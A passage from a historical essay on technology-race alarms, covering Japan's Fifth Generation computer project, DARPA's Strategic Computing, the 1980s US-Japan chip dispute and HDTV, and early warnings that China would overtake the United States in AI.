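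2. It looks through the facts for a child of Ann and finds Ben.
3. It looks for a child of Ben, finds Cara, and gives her name as the answer.

Each match counts as one logical inference, so the computer needed three to work out that Ann was Cara's grandmother, a fact it had not been given. ICOT wanted so much speed because a program that diagnosed illnesses or translated sentences would need thousands of rules and might have to try an enormous number of combinations to find an answer.

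Many processors could help because much of the search consists of separate possibilities. If Ann had three children, three processors could each look for the children of one of them. With thousands of rules, a thousand processors might follow a thousand lines of reasoning at once. But some steps have to wait for others, just as the computer could not look for Ben's children before it had found Ben. If a fraction *s* of the work has to be done in order, *n* processors are faster than one by a factor of

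1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

When *s* is 5 percent, a thousand processors are less than 20 times as fast as one.

Prolog was also a poor fit for the parallel hardware. It tries one possibility at a time and goes back when that one fails, and Furukawa's group found that it had no way to describe simultaneous work. They replaced it with their own language, KL1. When several rules apply to a problem, a KL1 program commits to one and drops the rest. This suited parallel machines much better, but programmers lost some of the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

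### The alarm in the United States

The best-known warning came from Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had pioneered *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing a disease. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, he and McCorduck predicted that this kind of software would dominate computing by the 1990s. They expected Japan to meet most of its goals and the United States to fall behind unless it organised a systematic effort of its own, though they were cautious about what form that effort should take.

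The book also made large claims for the technology. In a sceptical review for *The New York Review of Books*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted its praise for a "geriatric robot" that would keep old people company. Others were more impressed. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing it for the *New York Times*, wrote that it "points with a trembling finger" at what Japan had promised to produce within a decade. *Compute!* (1983), a home computer magazine, described it as a call to arms rather than a plea for trade barriers.

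Feigenbaum told Time that the United States was "squandering its lead at the rate of one day per day". Taken literally, this meant American research had stopped. The same article reported that dozens of American companies had started AI departments since the Japanese announcement.

He gave a similar warning to a House of Representatives committee, calling reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing". He suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency formerly called ARPA, might lead the American response. DARPA had funded his own research for years. According to Roland and Shiman, other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little", but Congress believed him.

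### The consortium, the law and the Pentagon

Some Americans had begun to respond before the book appeared. Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's computer science laboratory, "got on the horn and started screaming" to the heads of computer companies when he heard about the Japanese plan. Partly because of him, William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida in early 1982. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983 under Bobby Inman, an admiral who had run the National Security Agency.

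MCC was a research laboratory shared by competing companies, nineteen of which joined at the start. Each paid a fee and chose which programmes to support. The companies that paid for a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Over the next eight years the members put in about $300 million. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the Justice Department had recently pursued both under the antitrust laws, which punish companies for colluding. In 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act. A company that broke the antitrust laws normally owed three times the damage it had done, but a registered research venture would now owe only the damage itself. By 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered.

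The largest response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, had wanted for some time to expand research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and thought all three were ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme costing $648 million to $730 million. His main argument was competition with Japan, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 he had rewritten the proposal to stress military uses and present the Soviet Union as the rival, but the research had hardly changed.

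DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think the Fifth Generation was a major threat. He, Kahn and others had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and on the wrong technical path. But Cooper knew that Congress was worried. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, and he admitted using the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The argument was very effective. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, an influential aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and told him to ask for much more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

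Feigenbaum seems to have believed his own warning. Cooper, by his own account, promoted a danger that he considered small, which is threat inflation. He gave that account after the Japanese project had proved disappointing, so he may have remembered himself as wiser than he was. But the account is also unflattering, which is a reason to believe it.

The American response cost about three times as much as the Japanese project that provoked it. MITI spent about 54 billion yen over eleven years, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to about $417 million. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, and MCC cost another $300 million.

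### Why the Fifth Generation missed its commercial aims

In June 1992 MITI announced that it would give the project's software away to anyone, including foreigners. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the *New York Times* report, which said that ICOT had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Fuchi said that people who had once called the project reckless were now criticising it because "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

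ICOT built its parallel machines. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor in the last ones performed roughly 200,000 inferences per second. At that rate, the 1981 target of 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second would have required about 500 to 5,000 processors, assuming no time was lost in coordinating them. Furukawa expected a single large cabinet to perform a billion inferences per second by about 2000.

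By then few customers wanted a special machine for logic. Ordinary workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists, had become much faster and cheaper during the 1980s. Workstation makers sold to buyers doing every kind of work, so they could spread the cost of each new chip over many sales. ICOT had to design its own processors for a handful of machines, and each processor in its last model was only about two and a half times as fast as those in the previous model. DARPA made a similar mistake when it bought its researchers special computers for LISP, the language most American AI researchers used, just as the field was moving to workstations.

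The choice of language made matters worse, because most programmers never took up logic programming and KL1 was unfamiliar even to those who had. Companies could not easily try ICOT's larger programs either, because these needed ICOT's own hardware. In 1993 MITI began funding two more years of work to make them run on ordinary workstations, but by then the project had been over for months and most of the industry had lost interest.

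Faster machines also did little for the hardest problems. To translate "The vase would not fit on the shelf because it was too tall" into a language with grammatical gender, a program may have to decide whether "it" means the vase or the shelf. People can tell at once from their experience with objects, but a logic program needs a rule for this and for countless other things that people know without being told. Nobody knew how to write down all these rules, and searching a thousand times faster does not help if the necessary rule is missing. MCC ran into the same problem with Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge by hand and was still unfinished when the consortium closed. Computers eventually passed Fuchi's targets for speech and translation by learning from huge collections of recordings and text, with very few handwritten rules.

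The project did better as research. ICOT's staff wrote an operating system for parallel machines in KL1 and used it for chip design, theorem proving, and experiments in genetics and legal reasoning. They also made advances in *constraint* languages, in which a programmer states the conditions an answer must satisfy and the computer finds values that meet them. Ishikawa says around 100 young engineers worked on the project, while the *New York Times* estimated that it had trained hundreds or even thousands, presumably counting people at the companies. Fuchi had never promised quick profits. He told *Creative Computing* (1984) that there had been no commercial spin-offs so far, and that a country did not need a national project to get short-term benefits. Those who had described the project as a plan to capture the computer market were mostly foreigners.

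### What sceptics said at the time

John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP and a founder of AI, reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for Reason (1983). He expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel logic machines, which he called a straightforward engineering task. He doubted that it could make them intelligent within ten years, because common sense required "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense, and the answer was "no-one". ICOT did build the machines, but it did not make them intelligent in that time.

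McCarthy was not neutral, since common sense was his own research field and Prolog was a rival to his language, Lisp. But anyone who visited ICOT could have asked his question. He also disliked the apocalyptic tone of the debate, in which people wrote as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He pointed out that ICOT's 40 researchers were a tiny part of even Japan's computer effort.

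Other doubters focused on the technology. Bolter (1984), in *Daedalus*, judged that AI was "years, perhaps decades away from fulfilling its economic and military promise". He thought it would be a long time before a home computer could reliably summarize a copy of the *New York Times*. In December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money for Strategic Computing, two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented from the panel's support for the program. Both had led major computer projects and doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA said. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve. He recommended small, powerful computers of the kind the market was already improving, which turned out to be an excellent forecast.

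The main weakness in the alarm was visible by 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mistakenly treated a research plan as a reliable guide to what Japan would have in ten years. Expert systems were beginning to make money in narrow fields such as chemistry, but this was weak evidence that they would take over computing as a whole, or that a country late to adopt them would lose its industry. Feigenbaum and McCorduck still had good reason to take the Japanese project seriously, and the technical gamble was not foolish. Kahn's own draft of May 1983 aimed for logic machines that made 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the bottom of ICOT's range.

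### What the American money bought

Strategic Computing was as ambitious as the Fifth Generation, and it also failed to produce the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA's plan of October 1983 called for three military systems, which it hoped would force progress in the underlying technology. A driverless vehicle, for example, would need an expert system that applied about 7,000 rules per second, when the existing ones managed 50 to 100. Roland and Shiman describe what became of the main parts:

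| What DARPA wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| A driverless scout vehicle that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | Cancelled, though Carnegie Mellon University went on developing research vehicles |
| A computer assistant for fighter pilots | Cancelled after it had produced some useful parts |
| Planning software for naval commanders | Two expert systems in use by the late 1980s |
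| A general-purpose expert system that could be adapted to any field | Never achieved |
| Speech recognition | By 1989, a system that recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy |
| Computers with very large numbers of processors | Several fast machines that were hard to program |

Roland and Shiman judge that the speech programme met or exceeded its goals. That seems generous, since Kahn had wanted it from the beginning to handle speech in noisy places such as cockpits, and in 1990 it still could not.

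The most useful product was probably DART, a program that helped the armed forces plan how to load and route ships and aircraft. It cut days or weeks of work to hours, and in 1990 the Army used it to move a corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf. Supporters have said that DART's contribution to the Gulf War repaid everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without a supporting calculation.

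The parallel computers had a more mixed history. DARPA helped show that such machines could work, and by 1991 two of the designs it had backed had set speed records. The machines were best at scientific calculations, which divide neatly into equal parts. Kahn had recognised in 1983 that most AI programs do not divide this way. In 1993 the congressional auditors criticised DARPA for neglecting software and for favouring two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines, a start-up that filed for bankruptcy the following year.

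The Fifth Generation fell short because of its own choice of machines and languages and because its hardest problems were unsolved everywhere. Defenders of the alarm can point out that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these ten years, but no American programme caused the Japanese project's problems. The American spending therefore has to be judged by what it produced at home. By that standard, Roland and Shiman think DARPA spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes do. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of their book, is less sure. He notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what might have happened if Strategic Computing had backed networks instead of AI.

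DARPA never published its own assessment of Strategic Computing. By the end of the 1980s it had stopped mentioning the goal of machine intelligence and had moved the parts that worked into a programme for faster scientific computers. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress did not ask what had happened to the machines that were supposed to keep the United States ahead of Japan.

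## Japanese chips and high-definition television, 1985 to 1993

Japan did overtake the United States in memory chips, whereas the Fifth Generation project that had frightened Americans was a research plan. By 1986 Japanese companies were selling about three quarters of the world's main type of memory chip, and nearly every American competitor had given up. Defence advisers and executives wrongly expected the rest of the chip industry to follow memory abroad, and feared for American computers and weapons too.

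### How much of the market Japan took

The dispute centred on DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chip that holds the data a computer is working on. DRAMs from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers choose on price and reliability. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every three years, and a company that was late with it could lose its sales within months.

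The DRAM figures below come from Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). The other figures come from the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon.

| Market | Years | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMs | 1978 to 1986 | 70% to 20% | under 30% to about 75% |
| All chips sold on the open market | 1975 to 1986 | nearly 60% to under 45% | 20% to just over 45% |
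| All chips, including those that companies made for themselves | 1975 to 1986 | 67% to 50% | 25% to 39% |

People who said Japan had taken the lead in chips were usually talking about the open market. IBM, then the world's largest chip maker, put its chips into its own computers and sold almost none. The United States was still 11 percentage points ahead in 1986 if IBM and AT&T are included.

Exchange rates also made the change look more sudden than it was. Analysts measured the market in dollars, and a dollar bought an average of about 239 yen in 1985 but about 169 in 1986. A Japanese company that sold the same number of chips at home at the same yen prices therefore appeared to have increased its sales by about 40 percent.

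American companies did lose the DRAM business, though, and Japanese companies had mostly won it on merit. In 1981 a representative of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard presented evidence that Japanese memory chips had far fewer defects than American ones. American chip makers heatedly denied this but later conceded it. Japanese companies also invested about 28 percent of their sales in plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16 percent for American companies. Many of the Japanese companies had close ties to a large bank, so they could keep building factories during a slump and be ready when demand returned.

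American executives preferred to blame the Japanese government. Their lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, claimed that Tokyo had given its chip makers between $507 million and $2 billion from 1976 to 1982. The best-known programme provided $200 million over four years, plus interest-free loans. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, Irwin (1996) writes that the industry's sympathisers "wholly exaggerated" the government's role. Irwin was on the staff of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute and plainly disliked the industry's requests. But the Defense Science Board, which wanted to help the industry, also called blaming foreign misconduct a gross oversimplification.

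The crisis came in 1985, when American output of small computers fell by 8 percent after growing fivefold in three years. Chip factories kept running, and the price of a 256K DRAM dropped from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs, and Mostek went bankrupt. The only American companies still making them for sale were Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Boise, Idaho. A government working group later calculated that three quarters of the American companies' lost revenue that year came from the fall in demand and a quarter from lost market share.

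US officials had been slow to worry about Japanese competition. When executives told Robert Strauss, President Carter's trade representative, that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly answered, "So?" In 1979 the US International Trade Commission concluded that the American industry could keep its lead, a judgment that proved badly wrong for memory chips.

### What the Defense Science Board feared

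The Board's task force on chips, led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine, heard some fifty witnesses over ten months and published its report in February 1987. The task force argued that American forces relied on better weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers, and that better weapons needed better electronics, which needed the best chips. Only companies that made chips in very large quantities could keep making the best ones, and they relied on commercial customers to buy those quantities, since the Pentagon bought less than a tenth of the world's chips by value. Because American companies were losing the commercial market, the task force concluded that the Pentagon would soon depend on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips.

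The task force's argument was weakest where it extended the decline in memory chips to the rest of the industry. It thought that production of microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, would very likely follow DRAMs abroad. It warned that American companies might "very soon" be competitive only in small specialty markets. This concern was reasonable, because companies did use DRAMs to develop new manufacturing methods. But the task force itself ranked the United States ahead of Japan in microprocessors and custom-designed chips. It expected that lead to shrink, but Intel and others built a very profitable business on it.

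The task force was more cautious in describing current dependence than in predicting future dependence. The Board's chairman told the defence secretary that dependence on foreign chips was "modest today", although in some of the newest weapons up to several tens of percent of the chips came from abroad or went abroad for packaging and testing. *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987), an editorial in that October's Air & Space Forces Magazine, warned that if the trend continued, American forces would depend on foreign suppliers for critical capabilities "within the next decade". The worry about dependence was sound in the very long run. By the 2020s, more than thirty years later, the United States relied on Taiwan, rather than Japan, for most of its advanced processors.

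The Board wanted the Pentagon to spend about $200 million a year for five years on a joint manufacturing institute, and more on universities and research. *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, by McCarten, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, put the cost of the whole package at $2 billion. McCarten agreed that relying on foreign electronics was dangerous but thought the Pentagon was the wrong agency to rescue a commercial industry.

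### Fairchild and "The Japan That Can Say No"

Fairchild Semiconductor had trained many of the founders of Silicon Valley, but by 1986 it was losing money. That October Fujitsu, a Japanese maker of chips and computers, offered about $200 million for 80 percent of it. Fairchild's managers had asked Fujitsu to bid.

Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, and Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, opposed the sale of Fairchild. Bryen thought it could be "the opening gun" of a Japanese assault on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) describes months of argument inside the government. One official called the national security issue "a red herring". Fairchild made 35 to 45 percent of its sales to defence contractors, but none of them relied on it as their only supplier, and it did no classified work directly. It was also already foreign-owned, by the French-controlled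 oil services company Schlumberger.

Bryen had one good argument. Cray Research, which built supercomputers for the National Security Agency, bought a special type of fast chip from both Fujitsu and Fairchild. The sale would have left Cray with one fewer supplier, and the largest one remaining would have been Fujitsu, which made rival supercomputers. The government could have dealt with this by attaching conditions to the sale, but most of the public argument was about losing an American icon.

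No law allowed the government to stop the purchase. Fujitsu withdrew on 16 March 1987 because of the political opposition, before any agency had reached a decision. National Semiconductor, whose president had objected to the Japanese bid, then bought Fairchild for $122 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*. Fujitsu's offer had valued the whole company at about $250 million, so the alarm let an American competitor buy it for roughly half as much. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the president block foreign purchases that threatened national security. Navarro, Ramirez and Ryan's *Fairchild and Fujitsu Confront National Security* examines the amendment alongside the Fairchild case.

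Some of the most alarming claims came from Japan. In 1989 Shintaro Ishihara, a nationalist politician, and Akio Morita, the chairman of Sony, published *The Japan That Can Say No*. Ishihara wrote that American nuclear missiles needed Japanese chips to be accurate, and that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead. An unauthorised translation circulated in Washington, and Morita kept his essays out of the official English edition. Ishihara was right that a country can put pressure on a rival by withholding chips, as the United States has since done to China, but he overstated Japan's leverage. IBM, Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAMs in 1989, and Japanese companies would have lost some of their best customers in an embargo.

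By then most Americans told pollsters that Japan worried them more than the Soviet Union did. In the Holmes Report's *Japan Inc Meets Our Town USA* (1990), 68 percent rated Japan's economic threat above the Soviet military threat. The answers reflected relief about the Soviet Union as well as fear of Japan. A Gallup survey in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan* found that Americans thought tensions with the Soviet Union were at their lowest since the Cold War began, and that a majority feared Japan had already become the leading economic power. Gallup found that 77 percent saw Japan as an economic threat in 1991, compared with 24 percent in 2016.

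### The chip agreement of 1986

The American chip industry accused Japanese companies of "dumping", or selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make, and said that Japanese customers refused to buy foreign chips. In 1984, American companies had 83 percent of the chip market at home and 55 percent in Europe, but 11 percent in Japan. The industry had no direct proof of a government barrier. Irwin points out that Japan's largest chip makers were also its largest chip users, and preferred to supply themselves and one another.

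Under the threat of tariffs, Japan signed an agreement in September 1986. The US Commerce Department would calculate each Japanese company's costs every quarter and set a minimum US price for that company's chips. Japan would also stop dumping chips in other countries. A secret letter recorded the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Japan's government considered that this "can be realized". The Americans later treated that phrase as a promise, but the Japanese did not.

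MITI, Japan's trade ministry, could not order companies to raise prices, so it urged them to cut production. Some companies sold chips cheaply through other countries. Smugglers reportedly drove chips over the border from Canada and Mexico in cars whose boots could hold about 25,000 each. In March 1987 the CIA lured salesmen from a Japanese company into offering DRAM memory chips below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to Japanese officials. The foreign share of Japan's chip market had also hardly moved from 8.5 percent. On 17 April Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools.

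MITI's cuts then began to work, and Japanese companies benefited greatly. Demand for computers recovered, and the price of a 256K DRAM, which would normally have fallen, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. By one estimate, Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of DRAMs alone. In America, only Texas Instruments and Micron still had DRAMs to sell at the higher prices. Seven other American companies tried to set up a joint DRAM maker, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest or promise to buy from it.

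The minimum prices hurt American computer makers most. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that they hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, because they guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of them Japanese, and did not apply to chips sold in Japan. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organised other computer makers to oppose the minimum prices, which a new agreement dropped in 1991.

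The market-share target lasted longer. The foreign share of Japan's chip market reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, probably because MITI pressed Japanese companies to buy foreign chips and American companies had opened more offices in Japan. American chip makers gained some sales, but the agreement had been meant to rescue the American memory industry, and no company that had stopped making DRAMs started again.

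### What SEMATECH achieved

In August 1987 fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, a research consortium for chip manufacturing. It closely followed the Defense Science Board's recommendation, except that it could not sell chips. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. DARPA paid just under half of the annual budget of about $200 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from the members.

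SEMATECH began by testing manufacturing methods on its own production line. It gradually turned to helping American companies that made chip-making equipment, whose share of the world market had fallen from over 90 percent in the early 1970s to under 50 percent by 1986. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its budget on projects with them. Micron and another member left in 1992 and a third left in 1993, all complaining that the consortium had strayed from its purpose.

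American companies regained the lead in the world chip market in 1993, and many people gave SEMATECH part of the credit. Intel believed its payments to SEMATECH of about $17 million a year had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production. But SEMATECH had critics well before the recovery was complete. In 1992, Reason's *DRAM Scam* called SEMATECH's record a warning for anyone who wanted to copy it.

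The most careful test is by Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. They considered two reasons a company might join:

- **Commitment.** Research often helps a company's rivals, so each company does too little of it. A consortium could commit them all to doing more. This would justify a subsidy, because companies would otherwise be tempted to let others pay.
- **Sharing.** Companies repeat one another's research. A consortium could do it once for everyone, and each member could then spend less. Companies would have good reason to set this up without public money.

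The two ideas predict opposite changes in research spending. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's age, its usual level of research and the industry's ups and downs. Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. A reduction of 1.4 percent of sales comes to about $300 million a year, based on the $20.7 billion that members in the sample sold in 1991. The drop in spending supports the sharing explanation and weakens the case for the subsidy.

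Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after SEMATECH opened, while other companies' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The $300 million is therefore an estimate of how much more members would have spent without SEMATECH, not a cut in their budgets. The sample also included only six of the fourteen members. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later analysis from the National Academies, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. An effect of 1.4 percent of sales can fairly be called small, but the main estimates are between 2.7 and 3.8 times their standard errors, which is usually enough to rule out chance. The greater doubt is whether the companies that chose to join would have behaved like the others without SEMATECH.

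Irwin and Klenow found that profits across the industry began to rise in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work. They thought the weaker dollar, the trade agreement and the growing importance of microprocessors might explain most of the recovery, though Irwin, writing alone in the same year as their study, said the agreement had little to do with it. They could not tell whether SEMATECH had raised productivity. SEMATECH may well have helped the equipment makers, which their study did not cover, but nobody has shown that it caused the recovery.

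### High-definition television

In the late 1980s many people who had warned about chips began to warn about television. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, had been developing high-definition television (HDTV) since the 1960s. Its format had 1,125 lines per picture, compared with 525 on American sets. In 1986 Japan asked an international meeting to make this format the world standard for producing programmes. The US State Department supported the request, but European governments blocked it.

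Japan's transmission system, called MUSE, was mostly analogue. A detailed picture needed far more radio spectrum than a normal channel had, so MUSE sent about a quarter of the picture's points at a time and the receiver combined them. This worked well for still scenes, but anything that moved lost detail. The signal was designed for satellites and, even after this compression, was too wide for an ordinary American television channel.

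The fear was more about chips than television. An HDTV set would need a lot of memory and processing, so whoever made the sets might become the chip industry's biggest customer. In 1988 the American Electronics Association forecast that without a strong position in HDTV, American companies could lose about half their share of the world market in chips and personal computers by 2010. In May 1989 the association asked the government for $1.35 billion in grants, loans and loan guarantees. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office studied the market that year and doubted that HDTV would matter nearly so much to the rest of the electronics industry. The Bush administration turned down the request, although DARPA put $30 million into display research.

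The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, was meanwhile holding a competition for an HDTV standard. It wanted a system that would fit into an existing channel and leave people's old sets working. Most engineers thought digital broadcasting of such pictures was many years away, since a full high-definition picture takes about 1.5 billion bits per second and an American channel could carry about 20 million. General Instrument, an American maker of cable and satellite television equipment, proposed an all-digital system on 1 June 1990, the last day for entries.

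The digital system worked by leaving out most of the data. Much of each picture is the same as the one before, so the transmitter sent only the differences, along with instructions for moving parts of the old picture to new positions. It also encoded fine detail less precisely where viewers would hardly notice. Other American and European teams soon switched to digital designs. In February 1993 the Commission's advisers dropped NHK's entry, the only analogue system left, and the digital teams merged their work that May.

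Japan had started regular MUSE broadcasts in 1991, when a set cost around $30,000. Few people bought one, and Japan later switched to digital too. Because NHK had started early, it was committed to an analog technology that cheap digital chips were about to make obsolete.

The United States lost almost all of its television manufacturing despite General Instrument's success. Zenith, the last big American maker of sets, sold control to the South Korean company LG in 1995, and Asian companies went on to make nearly all the world's HDTV sets. The electronics association had predicted that the country would then lose much of its computer and chip industries too, but American chip and software companies became the most valuable in the world.

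### Why Japan did not overtake

Japan's lead in chips faded largely because the most profitable part of the market shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. Buyers could replace one company's DRAM, the main type of memory chip, with another's, so Japanese companies could win customers by making better and cheaper chips. A microprocessor is much harder to replace, because software written for one design will not normally run on another. As personal computers spread, most of their software was written for Intel's processors, which protected Intel from Japanese competitors however good their factories were. In 1992 Intel passed the Japanese company NEC to become the world's largest chip maker.

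South Korean companies competed for the rest of the Japanese chip business. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai were already entering the DRAM market when the 1986 agreement raised prices. The agreement did not bind them, so the higher prices sped up their entry. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker.

The exchange rate helped American companies too. A very strong dollar had made American chips expensive abroad in the early 1980s, but between 1985 and 1988 the dollar lost almost half its value against the yen. Japan's share of the world chip market still kept rising until about 1988, so the weaker dollar cannot have been decisive by itself.

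The Tokyo stock market peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost more than 60 percent of its value by August 1992, and land prices then fell too. The crash damaged the banks that had helped chip makers invest through slumps, and it began a decade of very slow growth. It explains the weakness of the Japanese economy in the 1990s well, but Intel's microprocessor business and Samsung's DRAM factories were already growing before it.

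Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who distinguishes inventing technology from spreading it, is more interested in the whole economy. He told The Wire China that Japan had led in new industries such as consumer electronics, HDTV and key chip components but had fallen far behind in adopting computers. Small Japanese firms computerising their records for the first time never made the news, but they mattered as much for productivity as exports did. Ding told Schneider that Japan reached about 90 percent of the American level of total factor productivity, which is output from given amounts of labour and capital, and then stalled in the 1990s. He gave Garcia a narrower gap, saying that Japan had risen from around 30 percent of American productivity to within 5 percent of it. Japan's output per hour of work, a simpler measure, never got that close to the American level.

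Ding blames Japan's stall on a shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum and built up a few excellent departments, while American universities could each start their own courses and attracted large numbers of foreign students. This fits the contrast between Japan's highly productive export factories and its much less productive service firms. It does not explain the American recovery in chips, which came before computers had done much for American productivity. Ding also names fiscal and monetary policy among the causes, and it is hard to say how much of the stall would have happened without the crash.

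People who expected Japan to become the leading economic power also overlooked its smaller population. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so even with equal output per person its economy would have been only half as large. The strong yen made Japan's economy look larger. In 1995, when the yen was near its peak, Japan's output converted into dollars was about 70 percent of America's.

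The United States never regained its old position in memory chips. South Korea leads in 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix, which grew out of Hyundai's and Goldstar's chip businesses, together make most of the world's DRAMs, and Micron is third. Elpida, the last large Japanese DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

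## Warnings that China will overtake the United States in AI, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020. "By 2025, they will be better than us," he said. He was wrong about 2025, because American companies still had the best models at the end of that year. Few later warnings were as precise. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, quotes Schmidt's forecast and reports that Google had fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 when the paper was written.

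People who warn about China and AI often run three claims together:

1. China will overtake the United States in AI.
2. China is racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.
3. The first country to build AGI, or the even more capable "superintelligence" that might follow, will gain lasting dominance over all the others.

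Any of these claims could be true without the other two. China could lead in everyday uses of AI without trying to build AGI, or it could try to build AGI and fail. If the third claim is right, even a rival that is behind would be dangerous, because it might still build AGI first.

Schmidt made the first claim in 2017. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, reportedly made the second that same year. The third comes mainly from people at AI companies and some security researchers. President Trump comes close to the third claim when he says "Whoever wins AI, wins", but he rejects the first and insists that the United States is ahead.

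### The first warnings, 2017 to 2021

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan's main goal was for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, with some of its technologies reaching that level by 2025. American readers sometimes confused the two dates. That December, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, gave 2025 as the year China intended to lead the world.

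Altman's reported warning went well beyond the plan. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme on the scale of the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the account, which *The New Yorker* published in 2026. When officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things." They looked into it and found no sign of such a project, and one concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The account rests partly on what officials remembered years later. If it is accurate, Altman inflated the threat by presenting a rumour as fact.

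Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, cited Chinese competition as a reason to limit regulation when he testified to the Senate in April 2018. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, he accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but said they needed room to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". This was a fairly mild version of an argument that technology companies later used against much broader rules.

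In December 2019 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* that China "stands today as a full-spectrum peer competitor" in both commercial and military uses of AI. In August 2020 Allison and Schmidt warned in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* that China might overtake the United States "in applying AI in the decade ahead". Their warning was more about the diffusion of AI than its invention. That decade runs to 2030, so it is too early to say whether they were wrong.

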